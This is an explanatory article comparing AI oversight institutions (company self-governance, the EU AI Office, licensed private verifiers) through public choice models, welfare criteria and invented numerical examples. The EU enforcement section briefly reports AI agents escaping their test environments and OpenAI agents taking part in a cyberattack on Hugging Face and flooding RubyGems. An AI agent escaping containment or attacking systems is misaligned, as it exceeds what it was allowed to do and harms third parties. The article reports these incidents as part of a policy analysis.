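# Comparing AI oversight institutions: models of self-interested actors and welfare criteria

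## AI oversight institutions and the dispute over how to compare them

An AI oversight institution is a standing arrangement of rules and bodies that checks how people develop or use artificial intelligence. The rules may be statutes or company policies, and the bodies may be government offices, company board committees or auditing firms. Several such arrangements became law or began work in Europe and the United States in 2026.

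People disagree about what is needed to compare AI oversight institutions. Economists of the public choice school model politicians, officials and voters as pursuing their own interests, and they want to model developers, regulators and perhaps AI systems the same way. Others think it is enough to decide in advance what counts as a good outcome and then look at the evidence.

### Three types of institution, with examples from late 2026

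Under company self-governance, a developer writes its own safety rules and checks its own compliance. A state agency checks developers from outside and has legal powers, which may let it inspect models or require a licence before a model is released. A licensed private verifier is a private body that the government authorises to check developers against publicly set goals. Real arrangements often mix these types, so it helps to ask who does the checking in each one and who can act on a bad result.

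The White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's preferred name for AI) is a current example of self-governance. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed it on 29 September 2026. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, describes a single page of voluntary commitments. The companies promised internal controls on their models, a team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to review the audits and enforce fixes. Trump called the pact "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism, as Baker Botts point out in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The signatories met officials on 3 December to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed to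 hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026 and will aim to have the board committees meet by 31 January 2027. Each company picks its own auditor, and under the Accord only its board can act on the findings.

The main example of a state agency with power to inspect is the European Union's AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive, and supervises compliance with the EU's AI Act. Its enforcement powers over makers of general-purpose models (the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude) took effect on 2 August 2026. Under Article 92 of the Act, the Commission may request access to a model, including its source code. Under Article 93, it may request that a developer reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini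 in *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The system involves inspection but not licensing, because the developer of a very advanced model has to notify the Commission but does not need its approval before release.

So far the office has mostly requested information. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In early November it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic further about AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) that had escaped their test environments. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter that urged European leaders to support the next steps, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. The letter also asked for the capacity to verify developers' claims about themselves. It is uncertain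 whether the office has enough staff for this. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites an estimate by the policy group Pour Demain that supervising general-purpose models will take at least 160 staff by 2030, and that projected staffing looks inadequate.

American state law contains parts of a system of licensed private verification. California's SB 813 and AB 1405, signed in September 2026, let the state credential private verifiers but do not require any developer to hire one, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains. Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, requires large developers of frontier models (the most capable ones) to undergo an independent audit every year. The earlier California and New York statutes on frontier AI contain no such requirement, according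 to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Under the Illinois law, these developers must also publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 72 hours, or within 24 if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to FOX 32 Chicago's *New Illinois laws in 2027*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement does not apply until 1 January 2028, as Latham & Watkins note in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

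Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, but the FRONTIER Act, a bill before the House, would bar new obligations on developers in the same areas that Illinois covers: risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. One of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed in November that stricter state laws should survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

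### The terms of the dispute

Restaurant hygiene is a more familiar case with the same structure. A town can let each kitchen check itself, send a council inspector, or require each restaurant to hire a private inspector from an approved list. To choose among these, the town needs a welfare criterion, which is a rule for ranking outcomes by how good they are for the people affected. The rule might weigh the reduction in food poisoning against the cost of inspections. The criterion is pre-specified if the town sets it before seeing the results, so that nobody can pick a measure because a favoured scheme does well on it.

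The town might also want to know what people will do under each scheme. Will the cooks scrub the floor in a week when they expect no visit? Will the council inspector open the freezer or just sign the form? Will a private inspector fail a restaurant that pays the inspector's fee? A set of answers is a behavioural model, a prediction of what each actor will do under a given institution.

Such a model can portray people in many ways, but the dispute mostly concerns two. A self-interested maximiser chooses whatever best serves his or her own ends, within the rules. A benevolent regulator does whatever is best by the welfare criterion. The benevolent inspector visits as often and judges as strictly as the town's health requires, regardless of friendship or fatigue. Public choice grew out of dissatisfaction with this second portrait. Economists had long described business people as self-interested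 while treating government as though it simply maximised society's welfare. James Buchanan, one of the school's founders, summed up his alternative as "politics without romance".

Self-interest here includes motives other than money, which may be a weak motive for many officials because civil-service rules protect their pay and posts. William Niskanen, who founded the public choice study of bureaucracy, modelled officials as seeking larger budgets. Others may care about their careers, a quiet life or freedom from blame, and these motives can lead to different decisions. A restaurant inspector has reason to find many dirty kitchens if he wants a bigger department, but few if he wants a quiet life. If he fears blame, he may close a kitchen on slight suspicion, since the public will notice an outbreak he missed but probably not a safe restaurant he shut. If he hopes for a job with a restaurant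 chain, he may be lenient with chains.

The assumption that an official is self-interested therefore predicts very little until someone specifies what the official wants. For example, the European Commission describes technical discussions with developers as the AI Office's "first tool of choice", with formal powers in reserve for cases where discussion fails. An official who wanted a quiet life would choose that order, but a benevolent one might too, if talking brings information faster than a legal demand does. Observers could tell the two apart only in a case where discussion had plainly failed.

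### The two positions

Public choice economists argue that a comparison that leaves out self-interest describes institutions as people wish they worked. An agency might do well if its staff were tireless and impartial, and self-governance might do well if companies put safety before sales, but the public gets the agency as its actual staff run it. Economists use the term "nirvana fallacy" for the mistake of comparing an ideal version of one institution with the known faults of another, and assuming a benevolent regulator makes that mistake easy. On this view, someone who expects companies to cut corners should explain why officials would not.

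Many people outside economics reason this way. The Illinois governor said there is no federal law because many politicians in Washington are "captive to special interests" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote one of the two Californian bills, argued that industry could not simply "grade its own homework" (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection and competition agency, has warned that companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors. None of them was talking about their own office, but a public choice economist would extend the suspicion to the governor, the legislator and the chairman.

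Supporters of welfare criteria need not assume that officials are selfless. They can argue that institutions should be judged by their results, which already reflect whatever motives people had. If towns with council inspectors have less food poisoning, at the same cost, than similar towns with private ones, a theory of the inspectors' motives adds nothing to the comparison. Such a theory may even bias the comparison, because an analyst who assumes that regulators serve themselves will tend to judge regulation unfavorably before examining any regulator. Rules based on that assumption may also make conscientious staff less conscientious by treating them as cheats. A criterion fixed in advance constrains the analyst without presuming that officials are selfish.

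Both positions have something right, and they collide less than it seems, because the argument runs together three questions that can have different answers.

### Three questions that need separate answers

Most people on both sides can accept that comparing institutions requires a criterion. Suppose that compulsory audits delay every new model by a month and halve the number of serious incidents. To judge whether the audits are worth having, someone has to say how much delay a prevented incident is worth. Public choice also needs a criterion. Buchanan and his co-author Gordon Tullock emphasize agreement, so they judge rules by whether everyone living under them could accept them, rather than by ranking outcomes.

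A comparison of institutions needs a behavioural model if it looks ahead, but not if it looks back. If two institutions have run for years in similar conditions, one can compare their results without predicting anything. No AI institution described above has such a record. The EU's enforcement powers date from August 2026, the Accord's signatories have until the end of December to hire their auditors, and the first compulsory audits in Illinois are more than a year away. Anyone who ranks these institutions now is forecasting how they will perform, which includes forecasting what the people in them will do. Assuming that people will follow the rules, or that they will behave as food inspectors have, is also a forecast of this kind.

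The EU's AI Act contains a duty to report incidents, but a comparison that credited the EU with full reporting on that basis would be wrong. Developers of the most advanced models must report serious incidents to the AI Office. The Act's definition of "serious" covers such things as deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and serious harm to property, and its drafters did not have cyberattacks by AI models in mind. The Commission interprets the definition more broadly in its guidelines, but these do not bind companies. OpenAI told the AI Office about a July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which about 700 of its agents took part. It did not report an incident in May, when its agents flooded a public library of software packages called RubyGems, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner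 responsible, said that Brussels had learned of some incidents from the press, as ECO reported in *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

The same episode suggests that the model need not assume that actors are self-interested. A company may leave an incident unreported because silence benefits it, because its lawyers read an unclear definition narrowly and in good faith, or because it does not know about the incident. LawAI thinks the second reason may explain part of OpenAI's conduct, and Virkkunen told ECO and other journalists that developers are sometimes unaware of what their own agents are doing. Heavier fines would help in the first case, a clearer definition in the second, and better monitoring in the third. An analyst who assumed only self-interest would recommend fines in all three, though fines might also give companies a reason to find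 out what their agents do.

Models of AI regulation can also make different assumptions about different actors' motives. Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe regulation as a sequential game in which a government decides whether to regulate and companies then comply or evade. If they evade, the government tightens enforcement or tolerates the evasion, and companies may eventually leave the market. Companies weigh costs against benefits at every step. Governments may pursue a national interest, or they may be subject to regulatory capture, in which regulation serves the regulated industry rather than the public. Even with governments' motives left open, the model yields predictions, such as that companies are more likely to comply when evasion costs more than compliance.

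Buchanan and Tullock claimed less for their theory than their reputation suggests. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), they allowed that not everyone acts from self-interest, that nobody need do so all the time, and that their theory might explain only an unknown fraction of collective action. They thought the theory was worth having as long as that fraction was not zero. This is a modest defence of including self-interest among the motives in a model, and it falls well short of showing that a comparison of institutions must exclude all other motives.

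The assumption that regulators are benevolent also needs evidence. Assuming that officials will do what the welfare criterion recommends is a bold prediction about their behavior. An analyst who declines to assume that officials are selfish, but then infers an agency's performance from its statute, has adopted the benevolent model without defending it.

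## What a welfare criterion specifies

Some welfare criteria require almost no assumptions about the people involved, but they settle very few comparisons. Ranking every option requires assuming a good deal more about those people.

### Types of criterion

The least controversial criterion is the Pareto improvement, a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. A clearer form for reporting AI incidents might be one, if it saves developers time and gives the regulator more information. Outcomes that allow no further Pareto improvement make up the Pareto frontier. Besley (2002), in *Welfare Economics and Public Choice*, calls being on the frontier a "rather minimal condition" for an outcome to be socially desirable. An outcome in which one person has nearly everything can be on it. The criterion also cannot rank two outcomes if each is better for somebody, and most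 choices between AI oversight institutions are like that. Compulsory audits, for example, cost developers money and make users wait, even if they benefit others.

A social welfare function can rank such outcomes, because it turns everyone's welfare into a single number. Take Ana, who uses AI at work and gains from quick releases, and Ben, a patient at a hospital that an AI-assisted cyberattack could shut down. If we can measure their welfare on a common scale, as *u*(Ana) and *u*(Ben), a simple function is:

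W = *a* × *u*(Ana) + *b* × *u*(Ben)

The weights *a* and *b* determine how much each person counts. With some invented figures, the totals are:

| Institution | Ana | Ben | Total, equal weights | Total, Ben counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company self-governance | 10 | 4 | 14 | 18 |
| State agency | 6 | 7 | 13 | 20 |

Self-governance ranks above the agency when Ana and Ben have equal weight, but the agency ranks higher once Ben's weight exceeds four-thirds of Ana's. Somemight give Ben that much weight because he did not choose to run the risk. The agency can also rank higher under a criterion that treats both people the same. Multiplying their welfare levels, which rewards equality, gives self-governance 40 and the agency 42.

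Cost-benefit analysis measures gains and losses in money instead of welfare. It adds up what people would pay for a policy's benefits and subtracts the costs to get the surplus. If Ana would pay $1,000 for quick releases and Ben would pay $600 for the agency's protection, self-governance comes out $400 ahead, though Ben may offer less only because he earns less.

Besley argues that surplus makes sense as a criterion only if the government can make lump-sum transfers, which are payments that do not depend on anything the recipient does, and society values a dollar equally no matter who has it. With such transfers, the government could take $800 from Ana and give it to Ben, and both would prefer self-governance to the agency. Without the transfer, Ben would be worse off under self-governance. Valuing everyone's dollars equally is a view about distribution, and Besley objects to economists who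 present it as a matter of efficiency.

Under an expected-harm limit, an institution passes if the sum of all possible harms, each multiplied by its probability, stays below a set level. Suppose the limit is ten expected deaths a year. An institution that leaves a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 of an accident killing 5,000 people passes, with five expected deaths. If the accident would kill 50,000, the institution fails, with fifty. The limit does not rank the institutions that pass, so choosing among them requires a second criterion, such as surplus. It also treats five certain deaths and a 1-in-1,000 chance of 5,000 deaths as equally bad. Anyone who considers the second worse would need a separate cap on the probability of very large accidents.

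### What fixing the criterion in advance achieves

After seeing the table, an evaluator who favors self-governance can choose equal weights, and one who favors the agency can double Ben's weight. Both choices are defensible, so it is hard to show that an evaluator chose the weights to get a preferred result. Publishing the weights before the evidence comes in prevents this.

Evaluators who announce their weights also find out what they disagree about. If one gives Ben a weight of 1 and the other gives him a weight of 2, they may accept the same evidence and still rank the institutions differently, and more research on incidents may never settle their disagreement. If they both give him a weight of 1 and still disagree, they disagree about facts.

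This protection is weaker when the results are easy to guess. Anyone can predict that a licensing agency will delay releases more than self-governance will, so an opponent of licensing can commit years ahead to a heavy weight on speed. Publishing the weight at least lets others object to it.

A welfare criterion also needs to specify in advance how outcomes will be measured. In *Rules for Robots*, an AI policy framework from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, Broughel asks regulators to state up front which data will track success and how often they will collect them. Otherwise, evaluators can choose the measure that gives the result they want. For example, the EU's definition of a "serious incident" is disputed, so an evaluator who picks a definition after a year of cyberattacks could get a low count from the wording of the AI Act or a high one from the Commission's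 broader guidelines.

### What a fixed criterion leaves open

A criterion can be fixed, published and precise but still leave out people who matter. If Illinois counts only its own residents, a law that costs them more than it saves them looks like a mistake, even if it prevents attacks on hospitals in Kenya. A criterion can also leave out people who are not yet born.

Small chances of catastrophe are harder to value because the result depends on probabilities that nobody can measure. If AI has a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing all eight billion people, the expected toll is 8,000 deaths a year. At $10 million per life, eliminating this risk is worth $80 billion a year. If the chance is one in a billion, eliminating it is worth $80 million a year.

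Broughel warns that cost-benefit analysis can mislead here, since almost any cost seems worth bearing for a small chance of saving humanity, a kind of argument philosophers call Pascal's mugging. He would instead require evidence that the problem exists and that the proposed solution would work. This is sensible for harms that recur, but evidence of a catastrophe that can happen only once may come too late. Broughel presumes there would be early signs. He also accepts strict controls where harm is fairly likely, devastating and irreversible; his example is software that would make dangerous pathogens easy to produce.

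A welfare criterion also specifies a time horizon. A two-year comparison includes the full cost of delayed products but will almost certainly miss a disaster that happens once a century. A longer comparison needs a discount rate, the yearly percentage by which the analyst marks down future gains and losses. A loss of $1 trillion in a hundred years counts as about $52 billion today at a rate of 3 percent, but only about $1.2 billion at 7 percent.

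### Arrow's difficulty

The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 why it is difficult to settle these matters using only people's own preferences, without an analyst choosing weights.

Suppose that Ana, Ben and a third person, Carla, rank three institutions. Ana ranks self-governance first, the agency second and licensed private verifiers last, because if outsiders must check developers, she prefers officials to paid auditors. Ben wants strict oversight and ranks the agency first, verifiers second and self-governance last. Carla distrusts the state and ranks verifiers first, self-governance second and the agency last.

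Ana and Carla prefer self-governance to the agency, Ana and Ben prefer the agency to verifiers, and Ben and Carla prefer verifiers to self-governance. Each option therefore loses a majority vote against one of the others, so whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the winner.

Arrow proved that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. With three or more options, no method can turn people's rankings into a consistent social ranking while meeting all of the following conditions:

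- It works whatever rankings people happen to hold.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the social ranking.
- The social ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.

Majority voting still gives a consistent result if everyone places the options on the same scale, say from lax to strict, and likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Ana breaks this pattern because she has a plausible reason to rank the middle option last.

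Rankings show the order of people's preferences but not their strength. Ben may stand to lose his hospital care while Ana would only wait a month for a product, and their rankings would not show this difference. A social welfare function can take it into account if someone is willing to compare Ana's welfare with Ben's. Besley points out that an analyst who writes down such a function assumes that these comparisons are possible and takes a position on how society should weigh them. Fixing the function in advance makes that position public, but someone still has to choose it.

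### Buchanan's agreement standard

James Buchanan wanted to judge rules without weighing one person's welfare against another's. He took the market as his model, where buyer and seller both agree to a trade and so presumably both expect to gain. According to the Fraser Institute's *The Essential James Buchanan* (2023), he saw unanimity as the political equivalent, because any weaker voting rule allows some people to make others worse off without their consent.

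*Peter Boettke's second comment on Brennan et al* (2013) traces this standard to a 1959 paper by Buchanan. In that paper, Buchanan treats an economist's proposed reform as a hypothesis, which fails if it does not win consensus among others in the political process.

A society that required unanimity for every decision would decide very little, so in *The Calculus of Consent* Buchanan and Gordon Tullock asked people to agree on the rules for making decisions rather than on each decision. They imagined an individual comparing the expected costs of different voting rules. One cost comes from decisions that others make against the individual's wishes, and it falls as the required majority rises. The other is the time and effort of reaching a decision, which grows as more people have to consent. The best rule minimises the sum of the two.

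The best voting rule usually requires less than unanimity, and everyone may accept that in advance, as the Fraser Institute explains. Unanimity or a large majority is better where outvoted people could lose a great deal. According to an Econlib essay, people are also more likely to agree on general rules than on particular decisions, because they do not know how a lasting rule will affect them. For example, someone who might either run an AI laboratory or suffer from its mistakes has a reason to want fair inspections.

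AI risk is a hard test for this standard because many of the people exposed to the risk take no part in the agreement. Liberty Matters' *Buchanan’s Communitarian Contractarianism* (2015) distinguishes two kinds of unanimity. Under individual unanimity, any group that agrees on something may go ahead. Under collective unanimity, the whole body politic must authorise it, and the essay suggests that Buchanan and Tullock, at least implicitly, hold the collective view. The White House Accord passes the individual test, since everyone who signed it agreed to it, but fails the collective one unless the president's signature counts as the consent of every American.

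Even collective unanimity covers only people within a country's borders. The patients of a Kenyan hospital, for example, belong to no body politic that could authorise an American model. Extending the agreement to everyone at risk would give eight billion people a veto and still leave out future generations.

A defender of the standard can ask instead what people would agree to if they did not know their own position. A person with an equal chance of being Ana or Ben would choose self-governance if she went by the average in the table, which is 7 for self-governance and 6.5 for the agency. If she wanted to protect herself against the worse position, she would choose the agency, which guarantees her 6 rather than 4. What she would consent to therefore depends on how cautious we assume she is, and that assumption plays the same role as the weights in a social welfare function. Moreover, actual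 developers know what their position under the rules will be.

The verdict also depends on the starting point, and Boettke says Buchanan's analysis has to begin from the situation as it exists. If there is no oversight now, a developer who profits from its absence can veto compulsory audits. If the law already required the consent of everyone exposed to a model, Ben could veto its release. The public could pay the developer to accept audits, as in a market exchange, but many people would object to paying a company to stop endangering them.

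Still, under Buchanan's standard, it matters that nobody asked Ben to agree to his $600 loss. The cost-benefit calculation leaves this out and only subtracts his loss from Ana's $1,000 gain.

### Criteria in AI governance work

Broughel's framework comes closest to ordinary regulatory analysis. It has four steps: show that a problem exists, define the desired outcome, list the alternatives (including doing nothing) and rank them. For the ranking, he recommends three established methods rather than a formula of his own. Cost-benefit analysis compares gains and losses in dollars. Cost-effectiveness analysis compares how much each alternative costs per unit of an agreed result, such as a case of fraud prevented. Risk-risk analysis compares the risks a policy removes with those it creates. A safety rule that raised energy prices, for example, could harm people's health.

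The framework includes no fixed assumption about compliance. Broughel asks for a theory, with evidence, of how each alternative would work, which could include a prediction of who will comply. However, his own expectations differ for firms and regulators. He writes that private firms often have "potent incentives" to solve problems they cause, but warns that special interests may capture regulators.

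He also implicitly weights scenarios when he argues for a default strategy. He sets out eight scenarios for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of activities. Resilience, which relies on markets and wealth to cope with shocks, is the best strategy in four of them, and prevention is never clearly the best. He takes this to support resilience as the default. But counting scenarios gives a scenario where the technology is harmless the same weight as one where it threatens human survival.

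*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) scores the texts of laws and bills. Its rubric has 31 weighted lines grouped under five policy goals: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. Within safety and security, for example, testing requirements carry 25 percent of the weight and whistleblower protections 10 percent.

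The software cuts each document into overlapping passages of 200 words. A language model converts the passages and the rubric lines into vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. For each rubric line, the software measures how closely each passage matches it by the cosine of the angle between their vectors, and keeps the highest score. The EU's AI Act scores 61.41 out of 100 on safety and security, and 52.89 on national security.

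These scores measure how relevant a text is to a topic, and Carvão and colleagues say the scores do not measure whether a policy is effective or desirable. The method does not distinguish between promoting something, restricting it and granting an exemption from it, so a bill that excused developers from safety testing could score well on testing. The calculation also leaves out compliance. Several of the 24 experts the team interviewed warned that a law's effects depend on funding and enforcement as well as its wording, and one suggested adding an enforcement line to every rubric.

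The instrument is more useful for making value choices visible. The team publishes its weights and code so that others can substitute their own. Its tests also show that the same rubric can produce different scores. The software gave the EU's Digital Markets Act 50.31 for antitrust, while two commercial chatbots gave it 100.

Kandasamy (2026), in *The Human Utility Factor*, offers the most explicit formula of the three. It concerns automation and jobs rather than accidents or attacks, and it multiplies three components:

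HUF = A × W × E

A stands for agency, which combines the share of people with access to work, whether wages reach a living-wage floor, and how much of the time freed by automation goes to family and rest. W stands for wellbeing, which rises as people gain time for family and rest. E stands for economic stability, which depends on income per head, inequality and employment. A score above 1 means automation has improved on the starting point. Kandasamy wants regulators to turn the formula into legal limits, including a ceiling on automation and a minimum level of redistribution.

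The numbers are not settled enough for this use. Kandasamy puts the minimum redistribution level for the United States at about 0.42, on a scale where 1 means that all the freed time benefits workers, but his formula gives about 0.24 with the values he lists. A Nordic-style economy scores highest in one part of the paper and a Canadian-style one in another. A cap on redistribution in the simulation may partly explain the change in ranking.

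To test the formula, Kandasamy simulated a government, an industry and a population. In one version, he programmed industry to move towards the level of automation that maximises the score, and the government to set redistribution at the recommended minimum. In the other, the actors learned by trial and error, with the score as their "sole reward signal". He describes the actors in the first version as self-interested, but no actor in either version had its own profits or budget to pursue. The simulation therefore assumes compliance, apart from random errors. Kandasamy acknowledges that his measure does not solve the political problem that firms gain from automation while others bear the costs.

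Even these cooperative actors satisfied the formula but defeated its purpose. Under American conditions, the learning actors automated 30 to 40 hours of a 40-hour working week. The extra free time more than doubled wellbeing, while agency fell to around 0.7 as wages dropped below the living-wage floor. Multiplying the two (0.7 × 2.2) still gives about 1.5, higher than the intended solution's score, so the gain in wellbeing made up for the loss of agency, which Kandasamy says multiplication prevents. He concludes that regulators should enforce the redistribution minimum separately from the overall score.

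## Why a criterion needs a prediction of behaviour

Kandasamy could score his policies only because he had programmed what industry and government would do. If he had programmed them to act differently, the same formula would have given different scores. Comparing institutions by any welfare criterion, even one carefully fixed in advance, requires a prediction of behaviour, because the criterion ranks outcomes and an institution's outcome depends on what people do under it.

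Let *i* stand for an institution, such as a licensing agency with its rules and staff, and *b* for a behavioural model. Together they produce an outcome, *x*(*i*, *b*), which includes the number of releases, the number of accidents and the money spent. The welfare criterion *W* gives that outcome a value, so an evaluator ranks institutions by:

*W*(*x*(*i*, *b*))

An evaluator with a welfare criterion *W* but no prediction of behaviour *b* can value any outcome, but cannot tell which outcome an institution will produce. An evaluator who is unsure how people will behave can use several models, give each a probability, and average *W* across them using those probabilities as weights.

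### An invented example

In this example with invented figures, a developer wants to deploy a model worth 100 to society. An accident would do harm of 500. Precautions cost 15 and reduce the probability of an accident from 0.12 to 0.02, which lowers the expected harm from 60 to 10. A careful deployment is therefore worth 100 − 15 − 10 = 75, and a careless one is worth 100 − 60 = 40. Running the oversight costs 2 under self-governance, 6 under licensed private verifiers and 10 under a state agency. The criterion is the value that remains after subtracting all costs and expected harm.

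| Predicted behaviour | Self-governance | Verifiers | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Everyone does their job | **73** | 69 | 65 |
| 2. Unchecked developers skip precautions | 38 | **69** | 65 |
| 3. Verifiers also pass every client, and industry captures the agency 30% of the time | 38 | 34 | **54.5** |
| 4. As in case 3, but the agency blocks half of deployments to avoid blame, instead of giving in to industry | **38** | 34 | 27.5 |

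In case 1, developers take precautions without anyone checking, so the cheapest institution wins. In case 2, they take precautions only if someone checks, and verifiers check at a lower cost than the agency. In case 3, verifiers check nothing, while the agency makes developers take precautions 70 percent of the time. The agency's score is 0.7 × 75 + 0.3 × 40 − 10 = 54.5. In case 4, half of the deployments bring 75 each and the other half bring nothing, so the score is 0.5 × 75 − 10 = 27.5.

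Every row uses the same criterion, but the best institution changes from row to row. Two evaluators with identical values could therefore support different institutions if they disagreed about behaviour. This could happen even if they agreed that officials are self-interested, since officials serve themselves in both case 3 and case 4 but have different aims in each.

The ranking also depends on the criterion. Suppose a second evaluator values the same accident at 100 instead of 500, perhaps because she counts only harm to her own state's residents. If everyone behaves as in case 3, self-governance now scores 86, verifiers 82 and the agency 74.5. Precautions still cost 15 but prevent only 10 of expected harm, so the agency's score falls whenever it gets precautions taken. The agency regains first place only if the evaluator values the accident at more than about 264.

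### How honest the verifiers need to be

Case 3 makes the harsh assumption that every verifier passes every client. If honest verifiers instead check a share *h* of deployments, each check turns a careless deployment worth 40 into a careful one worth 75, so the verifiers' score is 34 + 35*h*. This exceeds the agency's score of 54.5 in case 3 when *h* is above about 0.59. If developers are spread evenly among verifiers, this means that more than about 59 percent of verifiers must be honest.

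The threshold also depends on the agency. An agency that industry never captures scores 65, and verifiers would have to be honest about 89 percent of the time to beat it. If industry captures the agency half the time, verifiers need to be honest only 39 percent of the time. The evaluator therefore needs to estimate how often verifiers are honest and how often industry captures the agency. Studies of auditors and regulators in other industries can help.

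Assuming that everyone is selfish is a poor substitute for these estimates. If unchecked developers always skip precautions, verifiers pass everyone and industry always controls the agency, the scores are 38, 34 and 30, the same order as in case 1, where everyone does their job. Checking achieves nothing in either case, because developers in case 1 are careful anyway and here all the checkers are corrupt, so the institution that costs least scores highest. Verifiers or an agency can score highest only if developers need checking and at least some of the checkers do it.

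The 59 percent figure also assumes that developers cannot choose a lenient verifier. Suppose that six verifiers in ten are honest but developers may hire whichever they like. Developers who want to skip precautions will hire from the other four, and *h* could fall close to zero. The rule for assigning verifiers may therefore matter as much as how honest the verifiers are.

### Demsetz's argument for comparing real institutions

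The term "nirvana fallacy" goes back to a 1969 article by the economist Harold Demsetz. He objected to calling an existing institution inefficient merely because it falls short of an ideal, and preferred a "comparative institution approach", which asks which of the available institutions would handle the problem best. In *Alligators in Nirvana*, a speech she gave as a member of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Peirce points out that Demsetz still accepted an ideal as a standard for assessing all the practical alternatives.

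In the example, the ideal might be 75, the value of a careful deployment with no running costs. Self-governance falls 37 short in case 2. Whether the agency would be an improvement depends on its own shortfall, which is 10 in case 2 but 47.5 in case 4. Peirce retells the economist George Stigler's story of an opera contest judge who hears the first singer make mistakes and gives the prize to the second without listening to her.

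Demsetz was replying to a 1962 paper by Kenneth Arrow, who also proved the theorem about social rankings. Arrow argued that private companies invest too little in invention because it is risky, and that reaching the best level would require money from the government or another body not run for profit. Demsetz found three fallacies in this reasoning.

Harold Demsetz called one fallacy in Arrow's argument "the grass is always greener". Arrow had shown that the market fell short and inferred that government would do better, but examining only the market cannot show this. According to the Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach*, Arrow discussed some problems with government funding at the end of his paper, but they did not lead him to reconsider his verdict on the market.

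The "free lunch" fallacy is ignoring what a remedy costs. Arrow complained that the economy lacked markets for contracts that would let inventors pass their risks to others. Demsetz replied that such contracts might be missing because they would cost more to sell than they were worth.

The "people could be different" fallacy is blaming an institution for traits that people would have under any institution. Arrow pointed out that insurers leave some risks uncovered because insured people take less care, a problem known as moral hazard. Demsetz treated this carelessness as a cost like any other. He compared the uninsured risks to iron ore that companies leave in the ground because mining it is too expensive, which nobody considers inefficient. He added that government employees also dislike risk, and politicians especially dislike the risk of losing office. For example, he thought a better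 postal service was technically possible, but that politicians avoided improvements that might put postal workers out of a job.

The free-lunch argument is the easiest of the three to take too far. The Fraser Institute concludes that the absence of many of Arrow's contracts is a market success, because markets eliminate whatever costs more than it is worth. This is true only if the people who make the decision also bear its consequences. They largely do in Peirce's example. Her commission had proposed to exempt some small companies from paying an auditor to vouch for their internal controls, and she argued that an investor in a biotech company might rather spend the money on another scientist. That investor risks her own savings. In the invented example, precautions cost the developer 15 and save society 50, but much of that saving may go to people who never dealt with the developer. If the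 developer skips the precautions, that doesn't show that they cost more than they are worth.

Near the end of his article, Demsetz explained why he was more confident about abolishing legal monopolies than about replacing markets with public bodies. In a passage quoted in *Demsetz on Comparative Institutions* (2015), he says that market competition works in fairly predictable ways, but that critics of the market could not yet claim to predict how the government institutions they proposed would behave. These critics therefore lacked *b* in the notation above, though they had *W* and *i*.

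This is a reason to demand predictions about both markets and governments. Demsetz's confidence in competition rested on long experience of ordinary markets, but companies have been competing to build very capable AI for a much shorter time. An analyst who lists an agency's failings and then recommends self-governance has also examined only one of the options.

### Zhang's application to AI

In *Nirvana AI Governance*, Zhang (2025) argues that proposals for governing AI commit all three fallacies. He says supporters of human oversight list the weaknesses of machines without checking whether people would decide better. His example of a supposed free lunch is Article 4 of China's 2023 interim rules on generative AI, which he says forbids so many kinds of content that chatbots would refuse ordinary requests. He also criticises proposals to require language models to tell the truth or explain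 their decisions, arguing that people speak carelessly and cannot fully explain their own decisions either.

The last criticism is weaker than it looks, because a legislator can impose a duty of truthfulness while expecting developers to meet it only partly, just as a town can set a speed limit without assuming that nobody will speed. Whether the duty is a mistake depends on how developers would respond and what the downsides would be. In his criticism of the Chinese rules, Zhang does at least predict that developers will respond by making their chatbots refuse too much, though he offers no measurements to support this.

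Zhang's argument about licensing and auditing is most relevant to the choice between self-governance and a state agency. Zhang says that supporters of these measures point to the profit motive of AI companies but neglect the weaknesses of government, which include a lack of technical expertise, poor information and slow reactions. His demand for a comparison is reasonable, because showing that unchecked developers skip precautions rules out only case 1 of the example and leaves a choice among the other three. However, he does not identify a licensing proposal that makes this mistake, so readers cannot check how common it is.

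Zhang then predicts that, under sufficient market forces, AI companies will keep reducing the risks of their systems "automatically, voluntarily, and continuously". Developers behave this way in case 1. Combined with a pessimistic view of government, the prediction implies that self-governance is best before anyone has looked at the evidence. Zhang supports it by citing his own earlier article about regulating chatbot output and a general book on competition. The preprint cites only the article.

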